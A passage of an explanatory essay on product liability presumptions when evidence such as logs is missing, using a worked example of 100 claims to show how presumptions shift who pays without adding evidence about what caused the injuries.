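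Manufacturers object that such rules are unfair because a company may have to prove that its product did not cause an injury, which can be as hard as proving that it did. In its brief against the Tesla verdict, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes the related arguments that courts should not judge a 2019 car by later standards, that manufacturers should not become insurers for reckless users, and that large awards act as an "innovation tax". The Chamber is arguing about Florida law and very large punitive damages, neither of which the directive involves, but the worry about paying for harm that somebody else caused also applies to presumptions.

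Suppose 100 people bring claims in which the logs are missing, and the product injured 60 of them. If the court presumes a defect and a causal link in every case and the manufacturer cannot rebut them, the manufacturer pays 40 people it did not injure. If the court presumes neither and the claimants cannot prove their cases, the 60 injured people receive nothing. The better rule depends partly on who could have kept the evidence more easily. The presumption seems fair when a pedestrian sues a carmaker, because the carmaker can store crash data cheaply and the pedestrian cannot store any. It is less fair to a small developer whose customer runs the software on a private server and deletes the logs.

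The example also shows why a regulator should not count successful claims as confirmed harms. A presumption determines who pays when evidence is missing, without adding any evidence about what caused the injuries. The court would record 100 injuries caused by the product with the presumption and none without it, although the product caused 60 in both cases.
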